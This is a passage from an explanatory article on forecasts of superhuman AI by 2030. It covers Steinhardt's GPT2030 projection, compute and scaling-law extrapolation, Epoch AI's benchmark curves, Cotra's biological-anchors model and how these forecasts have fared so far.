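# Forecasts of superhuman AI by 2030: the GPT2030 projection, its assumptions and its record so far

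## What the GPT2030 forecast claims and the terms it uses

GPT2030 is a hypothetical large AI model of the kind someone in 2023 could have expected to exist in 2030 if the trends of the time continued. Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), posted on his blog Bounded Regret on 7 June, introduced the name. Steinhardt expected the model to beat people at coding, hacking and mathematics, and perhaps at protein engineering. He also expected it to think several times faster than a person and to run in enough copies to do more than a million years of human work.

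Steinhardt is an associate professor of statistics at the University of California, Berkeley, and now also heads Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems. He designed MMLU, a widely used set of exams for AI models, and did postdoctoral work at OpenAI, according to LawZero's profile *Jacob Steinhardt*.

Steinhardt wrote the post because the field kept surprising people who followed it closely. OpenAI's language model GPT-4, released in March 2023, was one such surprise. Steinhardt himself had been surprised earlier. In 2021 his research group, which had put together a set of contest problems called MATH, commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best score any AI model would reach on it. They expected 12.7% by June 2022. Google's model Minerva scored 50.3%, and the result came out on the day the forecast fell due. Steinhardt recalls in *AI Forecasting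 One Year In* (2022) that he had found the same forecasters too bold because they predicted just over 50% for 2025.

### Zeroth-order and first-order forecasts

Steinhardt traces these surprises to a habit he calls zeroth-order forecasting. People look at the best current system and add whatever improvements feel reasonable, which underestimates progress in a fast-moving field. A first-order forecaster measures the past rate of progress, extends it, and then asks what might slow it down or speed it up.

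The terms "zeroth-order" and "first-order" come from calculus. If $x(t)$ is the quantity of interest and $t_0$ is today, the zeroth-order approximation is $x(t) \approx x(t_0)$, and the first-order one adds the slope, giving $x(t) \approx x(t_0) + x'(t_0)(t - t_0)$. If the first-order approximation is applied to the logarithm of $x$, the straight line represents exponential growth. *Forecasting Zeroth and First Order*, Steinhardt's lecture notes for a forecasting class, uses "zeroth-order" more strictly than the 2023 post does, to mean assuming no change and predicting the average of the last few similar cases. This works well for predicting how long a homework assignment will take. It worked badly in February 2020, when many people assumed that the end of March would look like the middle of February, although a line through the Covid case counts indicated otherwise. A line through the number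 of free intensive-care beds would not have looked alarming, so the choice of quantity mattered as much as the decision to extrapolate.

First-order forecasts can fail when a growth rate can't continue. Tesla's revenue grew by about 50% a year from 2015 to 2020, and at that pace it would make up more than half of the US economy by 2035. The measured rate can also depend heavily on which years are used. The notes give a growth rate of about tenfold a year for computing in the largest AI experiments. A revised version, *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, compares two later record-holding experiments and gives a rate of about twofold. Over seven years, the first rate multiplies computing by ten million and the second by 128.

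The MATH benchmark shows why the adjustment step matters. The best score rose from 6.9% in August 2021 to 50.3% at the end of June 2022. A straight line through those two results passes 100% within another year, so the forecaster has to assume that progress slows at some point. Choosing that point is again a matter of judgement.

### Training, inference and the units

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. *The 50 Words That Explain AI*, a newsletter glossary, describes tokens as syllable-sized chunks, and Steinhardt counts each one as three quarters of a word.

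During training, the model processes a vast number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says the first and most expensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Inference is the process by which the trained model generates an answer to somebody's question.

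The usual unit for the computation used to train or run a model is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. One pass through the trained model produces one token and takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The computation used for training could therefore generate almost a trillion tokens, and Steinhardt's estimate of how much work GPT2030 could do starts from this ratio.

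A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models over time. MATH consists of contest problems that require written answers. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) describes MMLU as a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. A first-order forecaster can extrapolate from benchmark scores, but Bengio and colleagues warn that the scores alone do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a system will be in practice.

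Steinhardt also used numbers from forecasting platforms, which are websites that collect probabilities from many people. Hypermind, which ran the MATH contest, typically pays professional forecasters under a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities. Metaculus pools the predictions of a large crowd, and the GPT2030 forecast used several of its medians. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) credit Metaculus with good calibration on questions that have already resolved, meaning that events its users called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. They also point to a bias that arises because a platform has to turn a loose question into one that somebody can settle, and the narrower target is usually easier to reach.

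### The five claims

Steinhardt called the following five properties his "median bet".

1. GPT2030 is superhuman at specific tasks. He named coding, hacking and mathematics, and added recalling facts and finding patterns in large bodies of text. Protein engineering he listed only as a possibility, for instance if developers train the model on data like that behind AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures.
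2. It works at 5 times human speed, with a range of 0.5 to 20. The human yardstick is a thinking rate of 380 words a minute. A developer willing to pay five times as much per FLOP could raise the speed to 125 times human.
3. The organisation that trained it has enough computing power to run copies that do 1.8 million human-years of work, with a range of 0.4 to 10 million. At 5 times human speed the copies would finish in 2.4 months.
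4. The copies share what they learn, because they all have the same weights. Together they get through 2,500 human-years of learning in a day.
5. Its training data include modalities (kinds of data) beyond text and images. Steinhardt's candidates include molecular structures, network traffic, low-level machine code, astronomical images and brain scans, and he thought such a model might form concepts that people do not have.

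Steinhardt's human-year is a year of thinking around the clock. Someone with a 40-hour week works about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so one of these human-years equals more than four years of ordinary employment. Steinhardt lists the learning figure separately, but *How much is 1.8 million years of work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that it basically depends on how fast each copy works and how many copies run, so an error in the number of copies would also make the learning figure wrong.

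The ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile of Steinhardt's own probability distribution, so by his estimate each quantity had a 50% chance of falling outside its range. In a footnote he added that even these ranges were probably too narrow, because he had forecast only the main line of development and left out "other" possibilities. If his uncertainty about the amount of work follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a range with a 90% chance of containing the true value would run from roughly 40,000 to 100 million human-years. The speed range is lopsided, since its lower end is a tenth of the central estimate and its upper end is only four times the central estimate.

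The five claims rely on extrapolation to different degrees. The 1.8 million figure follows from trends in computing and data, with corrections. The speed figure is closer to an informed guess. Steinhardt spent more than ten hours on data about model sizes and chips, concluded that he was very uncertain, and settled on 5 partly because further speed would bring users little benefit. The claim about modalities rests mostly on incentives, since companies will want models that handle commercially valuable data, and text is running short.

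He expected this workforce to be bad at some things that people find easy. It would still have to wait for experiments, and he roughly guessed that it could run for several human-equivalent days before someone had to steer or reset it. He gave only a 40% chance that a general-purpose model in 2030 could assemble a scale-model Ferrari on its own. He thought the system was best suited to mathematics, because proofs need no laboratory and others can check them. In machine-learning research, he pictured it running experiments and writing them up while graduate students and scientists chose the direction. He also worried that hackers and manipulators could use the same abilities. His *GPT-2030 and Catastrophic Drives* (November 2023) sketches four disasters that such a system might cause or help to cause.

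### Superhuman compared with whom

Whether a system is "superhuman" depends on which people it is compared with. Steinhardt's post uses several comparison groups, and a system could meet one of these standards years before another. Scoring 50% on MATH is "better than most human competitors". A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad puts a system level with the best high-school students in the world. The post forecasts that GPT2030 will be better than most professional mathematicians at proving theorems. Steinhardt thought GPT-4 had probably already surpassed every living person in breadth of knowledge.

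Steinhardt defined a specific test for the mathematical claim. GPT2030 and the mathematics faculty of the University of California, San Diego, would try to prove five theorems chosen at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. GPT2030 passes if it proves a larger fraction than the median faculty member and takes less than the median time on those it does prove. The comparison is with the median professional, who may well work in another branch of mathematics. The theorem statements are supplied, so the test does not measure the ability to decide what is worth proving. Five is also a small sample, and a tie counts against the model. Steinhardt gave GPT2030 a 50% chance of passing, which is rather more cautious than his summary, where he wrote that it "will likely be superhuman" at mathematics.

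Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed calling an AI system "superhuman" only if it outperforms everyone, as AlphaFold and the chess program Stockfish do. On their scale of AI performance, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, a system is "competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" at the 90th and a "virtuoso" at the 99th. A model that narrowly passes Steinhardt's test would be only "competent" if the skilled adults are professional mathematicians.

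The bar can also be much lower. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, giving both the same tasks, instructions and tools. Steinhardt believed that most people would score below 50% on MATH. If he was right, Minerva was already ahead of the typical adult on that benchmark in 2022, though still below the level of a professional mathematician.

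*From AGI to ASI* (2026) reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for systems that are superhuman across virtually all tasks of human interest, which excludes AlphaFold however good it is at proteins. Steinhardt's claim about GPT2030 covers a narrower range of tasks. He preferred to call it a "sped-up worker", one with an odd mix of skills, and warned against picturing it as a "sped-up human".

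### Other projections to 2030

Steinhardt described one system, but other forecasts take different forms. Some are surveys of when AI researchers expect certain advances. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. Others are scenarios such as *AI 2027*, published in 2025, which describes in detail one possible future where AI takes over AI research. The forecast closest to Steinhardt's in method is *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned from the research group Epoch AI. It extends trends in computing, investment, data and electricity to 2030 and infers the least that AI should be able to do by then. It does not predict when general intelligence will arrive.

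## From training compute to benchmark scores

Steinhardt and Epoch AI use the same chain of reasoning. Developers have used more and more computation to train their largest models, so by 2030 they will probably use far more. Extra computation lowers a model's prediction error. Models with lower error tend to score higher on benchmarks, and models with higher scores tend to be more useful. Each step relies on both data and assumptions, and the later steps rely more on assumptions.

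Epoch AI accepts that better algorithms and data also matter. It starts from compute because the algorithms that lasted are mostly the ones that let developers use more of it, and because it expects developers to run short of chips before ideas. It calls this expectation a key uncertainty. If compute is not the bottleneck, AI could improve faster than Epoch AI forecasts.

### Training compute up to 2030

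Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,200 AI systems and estimates their training compute where it can. Many companies no longer publish the figure, so recent entries are often inferred from chips, spending and training time. Training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010. For the largest language models since 2020, Epoch estimates a factor of about 5 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. The trend has passed a modest test, since extending it from 2020 would have predicted the compute of 2024's largest training run about right.

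Steinhardt did not fit a trend of his own. He combined two existing projections. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues had analysed more than 500 models in 2022 and arrived at 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP for the largest run of 2030, with a range from 5.1 × 10²⁶ to 3.0 × 10³⁰. The Metaculus crowd expected 2.3 × 10²⁷ by January 2031. Steinhardt took the geometric mean:

$$\sqrt{(4.7\times10^{28})\times(2.3\times10^{27})}\approx 1.04\times10^{28}$$

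This is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, which suits two guesses that differ by a factor of twenty. An ordinary average would be 2.5 × 10²⁸, which mostly reflects the larger guess.

Steinhardt's figure of 10²⁸ FLOP is about 500 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An increase of that size takes $\ln 500/\ln 5\approx3.9$ years if training compute grows 5 times a year, and 4.5 years if it grows 4 times a year. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so at the historical pace somebody would train a 10²⁸ model during 2027. Reaching 10²⁸ by January 2030 requires growth of only 2.5 times a year, so Steinhardt's figure already implied a considerable slowdown. The projection by Besiroglu and colleagues alone would have required only about 3.1 times a year, and averaging it with the Metaculus figure lowered the rate further.

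Epoch's 2025 projection is ten times higher. It extends the 4-to-5-fold trend to reach 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, which would have taken the largest AI cluster of 2020 more than 3,000 years. Epoch describes this as 1,000 times the compute of the leading models at the time, a jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The multiple is only about 200 if the starting point is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

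| Training run or projection | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.016 |
| GPT-4 (2023), estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Grok 4 (2025), estimate | 5 × 10²⁶ | 25 |
| Metaculus, for January 2031 | 2.3 × 10²⁷ | 115 |
| Steinhardt, for 2030 | 1 × 10²⁸ | 500 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, for 2030 | 4.7 × 10²⁸ | 2,350 |
| Epoch AI, for 2030 | 1 × 10²⁹ | 5,000 |

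Could anyone actually carry out a run of that size? Epoch looked at money, chips and power, and found no obstacle that would clearly stop the trend before 2030. (Text written by people may run out sooner, but Epoch expects other kinds of data to fill the gap.)

Epoch worries most about money. The chips and buildings for such a run would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of the US economy. A single model's share of that cost would be in the billions, since the owner can use the same machines for other work afterwards. Epoch thought the spending plans of 2025 were enough to continue the trend until 2028. After that, investors have to believe in the returns, and the argument becomes slightly circular, because compute growth depends on AI becoming more valuable, which in turn depends on compute growth.

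The world's installed stock of leading AI chips was growing 2.3 times a year, only about half as fast as the largest training runs. Epoch AI argued that there was still room for larger runs because a frontier run used about 2.5% of the stock. At that rate, the stock grows 64-fold in five years. If runs don't get any longer, one 200 times larger would then need about 8% of the world's leading AI chips, which seems feasible. A run 1,000 times larger would need about 39%, and it's hard to see one company getting that many. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute for all purposes, according to Epoch.

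Training runs have been getting longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. They can't lengthen indefinitely, because a model that trains for too long will be outperformed by one that starts later on better chips with better algorithms. Epoch AI warns that overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. If "a third" means a third on a logarithmic scale, compute would then grow 2.5 to 2.9 times a year, and developers would have to add chips faster to make up the difference.

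Epoch AI projects that the largest training run of 2030 will draw about 10 gigawatts, more than all but the very largest power stations produce. By September 2026, the largest data centre on Epoch's list, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic, had a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. A 10-gigawatt run would probably have to be spread over many sites. Google has trained across several data centres since its first Gemini models, but not at this scale.

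Developers divide their chips between training models and running them for users (inference). Epoch thinks both uses will grow together, because a better-trained model needs less computation to reach the same quality of answer. It gives the example of a lab that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference. If a tenfold increase in either can make up for a tenfold cut in the other, the lab could get the same results with 10 units on each, reducing its total compute from 101 units to 20.

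### The record after Grok 4

In September 2026, Grok 4's training run was still the largest known. If the historical trend had continued, the record would have risen five- to sevenfold in the fourteen months after Grok 4's release, to around 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

This could mean that growth has slowed, or only that companies have stopped disclosing their compute. There is some evidence that they have changed how they spend it. Earlier GPT models were each about a hundred times larger than the one before, and a GPT-5 on the same pattern would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP for the first stage of training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI broke the pattern in 2025, after developers had found that they could get more out of a smaller model by training it further to reason step by step and by letting it think for longer before answering.

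Spending, by contrast, has grown quickly. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against 433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in spending at 4 times a year for Anthropic and 3 times for OpenAI. But this money also pays for experiments and answering customers, so the totals don't show how large the biggest training run was. The writer Dror Poleg, who charts the record for training compute from Epoch's database, still described its growth as exponential in August 2026, but one flat year would hardly be visible on a chart that starts in 2010.

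This uncertainty matters more for Epoch's forecast than for Steinhardt's. If the pessimistic reading is right and nobody had trained a model with more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by December 2026, compute would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year to reach Steinhardt's 10²⁸ by the start of 2030, which is well below the historical rate. Reaching Epoch's 10²⁹ would take 5.6-fold growth a year, which is faster than the trend Epoch extrapolated.

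### From compute to prediction error

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's prediction error to its size and its training data. The best-known one is the Chinchilla law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of weights in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training data. The loss, $L$, measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The constant $E$, about 1.69, is the part of the loss that no model can remove, since people's writing is never fully predictable. The other constants have fitted values of $A\approx406$, $B\approx411$, $\alpha\approx0.34$ and $\beta\approx0.28$.

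Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so the compute is $C\approx6ND$. With a fixed budget, a developer who wants a bigger model has to train it on less data. The lowest loss comes from balancing the two, which gives

$$N\propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}\approx C^{0.45},\qquad D\propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}\approx C^{0.55}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated both exponents in two other ways and got values close to 0.5. Forecasters generally round to 0.5, which means that model size and data should each grow with the square root of compute. With 100 times as much compute, a developer should train a model 10 times larger on 10 times as much data. The usual ratio is about 20 tokens per weight, so a 10²⁸ FLOP run would train a model with roughly 9 trillion weights on 180 trillion tokens. Steinhardt instead used the square-root rule to estimate how many copies of GPT2030 its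 owner could run.

This link is well measured, but only over a limited range. The Chinchilla team fitted its constants to about 400 models, the largest with some 16 billion weights. A 9-trillion-weight model is more than 500 times larger. Epoch says there is little public evidence that such scaling laws have broken down at larger sizes, and no particular reason to expect them to.

It is hard to tell from a model's loss what the model can do. According to the formula, a well-balanced model trained with GPT-4's budget would have a loss of about 1.84, and one trained with 500 times the compute would have a loss of 1.75. That means the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token rises from 16% to a little over 17%. Nobody could tell from those two numbers whether the second model can find a security hole in a web browser.

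Part of the reason is that the loss averages over every token. Most tokens in a mathematical proof are routine, and the few that determine whether the proof works barely affect the average. Long tasks also magnify small differences in accuracy per step. If a task takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37%. A smooth improvement in prediction can therefore look like a sudden new ability, and the scaling law doesn't predict when that will happen. Developers also now put a growing share of compute into a later stage of training that rewards correct answers, which the Chinchilla formula doesn't cover.

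Forecasters have to look directly at how test scores vary with compute. The two are related, but only loosely. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, differences in training compute account for 45% of the variation in models' scores, according to Epoch, and everything else that developers do differently accounts for the rest.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was a good test of this looseness. The model was very large, but it disappointed many people. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. Yet Epoch calculates that GPT-4.5 scored about 20% higher than its predecessor GPT-4o on GPQA and 26% higher on the hardest MATH problems. Models had typically gained 14% and 19% on these tests for each tenfold increase in compute, so the result was roughly on trend. People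 were still disappointed because other methods by then gave more improvement for the money.

### Fitting S-curves

Given how weak the link through prediction error is, it may be surprising that *AI in 2030* doesn't use it for its benchmark forecasts. Epoch fits scores against the calendar. Its researchers choose benchmarks that bear on a field of research, collect published scores, and keep those that were plausibly the best at the time. They rescale each score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1. If $r$ is the raw score and $c$ the score from guessing, then

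$$s=\frac{r-c}{1-c}$$

Then they fit an S-shaped curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve:

$$s(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t-t_{1/2})}}$$

Here $t_{1/2}$ is the date at which the score reaches one half, and $k$ sets how steep the curve is. Rearranging the formula gives $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}=k(t-t_{1/2})$, a straight line in the logarithm of the odds, so this is still a first-order forecast in Steinhardt's sense. The formula never predicts scores above 100%. It also means that going from 10% to 50% takes as long as going from 50% to 90%, and that going from 90% to 99% takes about as long as going from 50% to 92%.

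The only input to this formula is the date, so it doesn't include compute. Epoch uses the compute projection as a reason to believe that the trend in scores will continue. A big advantage of this approach is that the trend already includes the effects of better algorithms, better data and longer thinking, so nobody has to estimate them separately. But forecasters can't use the curve to predict what would happen if compute growth halved.

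The fit assumes that a perfect score is possible. Some benchmarks have errors in their answer keys, so their true ceiling is a bit lower. On RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, nobody knows the highest achievable score, and Epoch picked a value from the low end of the estimates. Epoch also draws a band around each curve that should contain 90% of new results. It calculates the band by assuming that the S-curve is the right shape, and says its real uncertainty is larger.

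The method works only once scores have risen above chance. When models are only guessing, $s$ is zero, its log-odds are undefined, and an S-curve that will rise steeply next year looks the same as one that will do so in 2040. Guessing on a four-option test with 200 questions gives a score of 25%, typically plus or minus 3 points, and this random variation is enough to hide the first signs of ability.

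Scores on FrontierMath rose from near zero faster than anyone could have predicted by fitting a curve to the earlier scores. Epoch published this collection of very hard mathematics problems in late 2024. The best score was about 2% when the forecaster Ajeya Cotra registered a prediction for the benchmark that December. Roughly a week later, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had reached about 24%, as Cotra recounts on her blog Planned Obsolescence.

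Epoch acknowledges this gap and calls its forecasts a minimal baseline. In 2025 it gave proving a substantive new theorem without help as an example of a task without a trend, though it thought AI might plausibly do this before 2030. A year later, OpenAI reported on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Epoch's baseline left out what may be the most important result in the field.

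### One scale for many benchmarks

Individual benchmarks have short lives. Models go from hopeless to nearly perfect in a couple of years, and after that the test no longer separates good models from better ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index joins many benchmarks into one long scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, which resembles the statistics that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, each model gets a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark a difficulty $D_b$. With a slope $\alpha_b$ for each benchmark, the expected score is

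$$s_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because different models have been tested on some of the same benchmarks, Epoch AI can estimate all the capabilities and difficulties together, even though no model has been tested on every benchmark. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. Epoch also publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an index value into an expected score.

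This approach assumes that one number can summarize most of a model's ability. A model that is very good at mathematics but poor at reading charts gets a middling index, so its expected score will be too low in mathematics and too high in chart reading.

The best score on the index rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, according to Epoch AI. Models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. The capability trend can therefore diverge from the compute trend when a new training method speeds up progress. A forecaster who had extended the slower trend would have been about ten points too low after fifteen months.

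Cotra used the index for her 2026 forecasts. The top score at the time was 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and she assumed it would grow by 15.5 points a year. That gives 169.5 for the end of 2026, and her forecast was 169. According to Epoch's conversion, a model at 169 should score about 85% on tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath, the three original levels of difficulty. Cotra expected nearer 80%, since progress would probably slow as scores approached the maximum. The conversion formula already included a slowdown, because its S-curve flattens near the top, and her discount added to it. For tier 4, a harder set that Epoch added in the summer of 2025, she used the score the index implied without adjustment.

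By the middle of June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the top score of 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, ProPakistani reported. At 15.5 points a year, Cotra's projection rose 7.1 points in five and a half months to 161.1, almost exactly the actual top score. The year-end figure will be harder to judge, because Epoch switched the index to a new statistical model on 4 November.

FrontierMath scores rose much faster than Cotra expected. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on tier 4, the hardest tier, and a model that can do that would almost certainly score above 85% on the three easier ones. The index tracked average progress well up to June but was a poor guide to FrontierMath, which tests a subject that developers were working on especially hard. Cotra's 80% was reasonable given what she knew, but her adjustment went in the wrong direction.

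### Biological anchors

Six years earlier, in a 2020 report on "biological anchors" for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Cotra had tried to estimate when somebody could afford to train an AI with human-level general abilities. This was more ambitious than extrapolating a benchmark, which requires only a starting point and a slope. Cotra also needed to know how much compute such an AI would take, and nobody had ever measured that.

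Cotra looked to biology for an estimate. One approach, or "anchor", starts from the computing power of the human brain, as Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. It assumes that the AI needs about as much computation as a brain to run, and that each weight accounts for about 10 FLOP. The model then has some 10¹⁵ weights, against 10¹¹ for GPT-3. Scaling laws from earlier AI projects put the training at $H\times10^{30}$ FLOP, where $H$ is the "horizon", the time in seconds it takes to find out whether an action was any good. The horizon is one second for someone at a slot machine, but might be ten years, or about 300 million seconds, for someone starting a company. Other anchors included one that counted all the computation in animals' brains over the course of evolution. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them.

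The date then follows from division on a logarithmic scale. If training today's best model takes $C_0$, human-level AI takes $C^*$, and effective compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, the wait is

$$T=\frac{\ln(C^*/C_0)}{\ln g}$$

"Effective" compute counts improvements in algorithms as additional compute. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given result counts the same as doubling the hardware.

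Cotra's median fell in the 2050s. In 2026 Alexander revisited the calculation in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's report card on Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model. Crox compared the assumptions with Epoch's measurements. Cotra and Davidson had been nearly right about companies' willingness to spend and the falling price of computation. Their big mistake was assuming that algorithmic efficiency would improve by 30% a year, when it improved by about 200%, or tripled. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6 times a year, and the measured figure was 10.7.

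Alexander describes the distance as about twelve orders of magnitude. Crossing it takes 21.6 years at the old growth rate of 3.6 times a year, and 11.7 years at the corrected rate of 10.7. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress, and leaving physical compute growing at the 2.8 times a year implied by the old numbers, gives about 13 years, so nearly all of the error came from that one parameter. Cotra's full model gave a date later than 2020 plus 21.6 years because it doesn't hold growth constant and spreads its probability over several anchors. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, it gave 2030.

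Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this parameter. Her main source was a 2020 study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for human-level AI, since researchers can't optimise directly for something that doesn't exist yet. Her estimate would have been far too low even without that adjustment. The study measured progress on an old, easy task where researchers had already made most of the efficiency gains, and later work found much faster gains at the frontier.

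A reader on Astral Codex Ten proposed a less flattering explanation, that a date in the 2050s may have just sounded respectable in 2020, and that if the algorithm figure had been higher, some other number would have been lower to compensate. Alexander replied that Cotra had relied on the only usable study of its kind, which left her little room to steer the result. The reader answered that Cotra's later revision had shortened the timeline through about five changes, none of them a plain increase in that parameter, so she had other ways to adjust the result. Outsiders can't really settle this, but the worry applies to any model with enough adjustable parts, including those that produce early dates.

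Several people criticised the report at the time. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that a model with many parts could depend almost entirely on one or two of them. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had used fixed values instead of ranges for important quantities, and he guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. I think Hobbhahn's point applies most widely to other forecasts.

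Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider likely. With a wide range for algorithmic progress, it would have given those dates a much higher chance.

Steinhardt and Epoch avoid this problem. Neither needs to know how much compute human-level AI would take, and a curve of benchmark scores against dates already includes algorithmic progress at its past rate. But they don't forecast when human-level AI will arrive, as Cotra does.

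### Benchmarks and real work

The link from benchmark scores to useful abilities has the least data behind it. Benchmark tasks come with exact instructions, everything the model needs and a quick way to mark the answer, while ordinary jobs come with vague or changing instructions and missing files. Developers can also tune a model to a popular test, on purpose or by accident, and raise its score without making it much better at anything else.

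Epoch AI grants most of this, but replies that developers overfitted to earlier benchmarks too, and the models that solved those benchmarks were still clearly more capable than the ones before. Models may solve a test before they fully master the skill it measures, and researchers then build the next test from what models still get wrong. On this view, an extrapolated curve may overstate real ability but still gives some information about future ability. Epoch also checks its curves against how people already use AI and against the opinions of experts in each field. It treats the spread of AI through workplaces as a separate question, which depends on reliability, cost, specialist data and how much a firm has to reorganise.

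Epoch's own staff have since produced some of the best evidence for the objection. In November 2026 they gave six models real tasks from their work, and none met the standard the staff would expect of an employee. The six included the top two models on the capabilities index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Epoch AI.

Looking back at her forecasts for 2025, Cotra found that she had been too optimistic about nearly every benchmark but far too pessimistic about revenue. She had expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of about $17 billion by December 2025, but the actual figure was $30.5 billion. She suspects that her starting figure was too low, which would explain part of the error. Customers were evidently finding uses for models that scored lower on tests than she had predicted.

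The Remote Labor Index is designed to measure the gap directly. It gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the results. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. In 2026 Fable 5 completed 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, while GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. Even 15.8% is far below the 98% reached on FrontierMath, so inferring usefulness directly from a mathematics score would greatly overestimate it. But the score is now far enough above zero for a forecaster to fit a curve to it. In log-odds, the step from 2.5% to 15.8% is slightly larger than the step from 15.8% to 50%. If the pace holds, the best agent will reach 50% in less time than it took to go from 2.5% to 15.8%, though two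 data points can't establish that it will hold.

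## Forecasts and results in coding

In 2023 Steinhardt based his coding forecast mostly on programming puzzles. Some came from LeetCode, a website where people practise short problems like those in technology companies' job interviews. GPT-4 did better than a strong human baseline on LeetCode problems that appeared after its training data ended, and it also passed mock interviews for several large companies. It did less well on Codeforces, which runs timed programming contests, but DeepMind's AlphaCode, built for such contests, already matched the median competitor there.

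Steinhardt took his date from a harder collection called APPS, short for Automated Programming Progress Standard. *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (2021) describes 10,000 problems from contest and practice sites, ranging from beginners' exercises to university-level competition. The model reads a problem of about 300 words and writes a program, and an average of 21 test cases per problem check whether it works. The Parsel method had recently scored 25.5%, against 7.8% for AlphaCode. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a median date of 2027 for a score of 80%, which Steinhardt thought would beat all but the very best people.

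### What became of the APPS question

The forecast came from Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021), which counts only competition-level problems that the AI solves on its first try. In July 2025 the median of its 140 forecasters was 5 April 2027, so it had hardly changed after two years of progress. They also gave a 25% probability to dates up to 21 July 2025, when the question was still open. Perhaps some of them thought a model could already do it and nobody had published the result.

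Few people were still running APPS on strong models. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a survey, gives 23.3% as the best first-try score on the competition problems, achieved by GPT-4 with a technique called CodeChain. The survey's APPS results include no stronger model. Metaculus' companion question (2022), on the best first-try score for the beginners' problems, was due to resolve at the end of 2025 but was still unresolved in June 2026.

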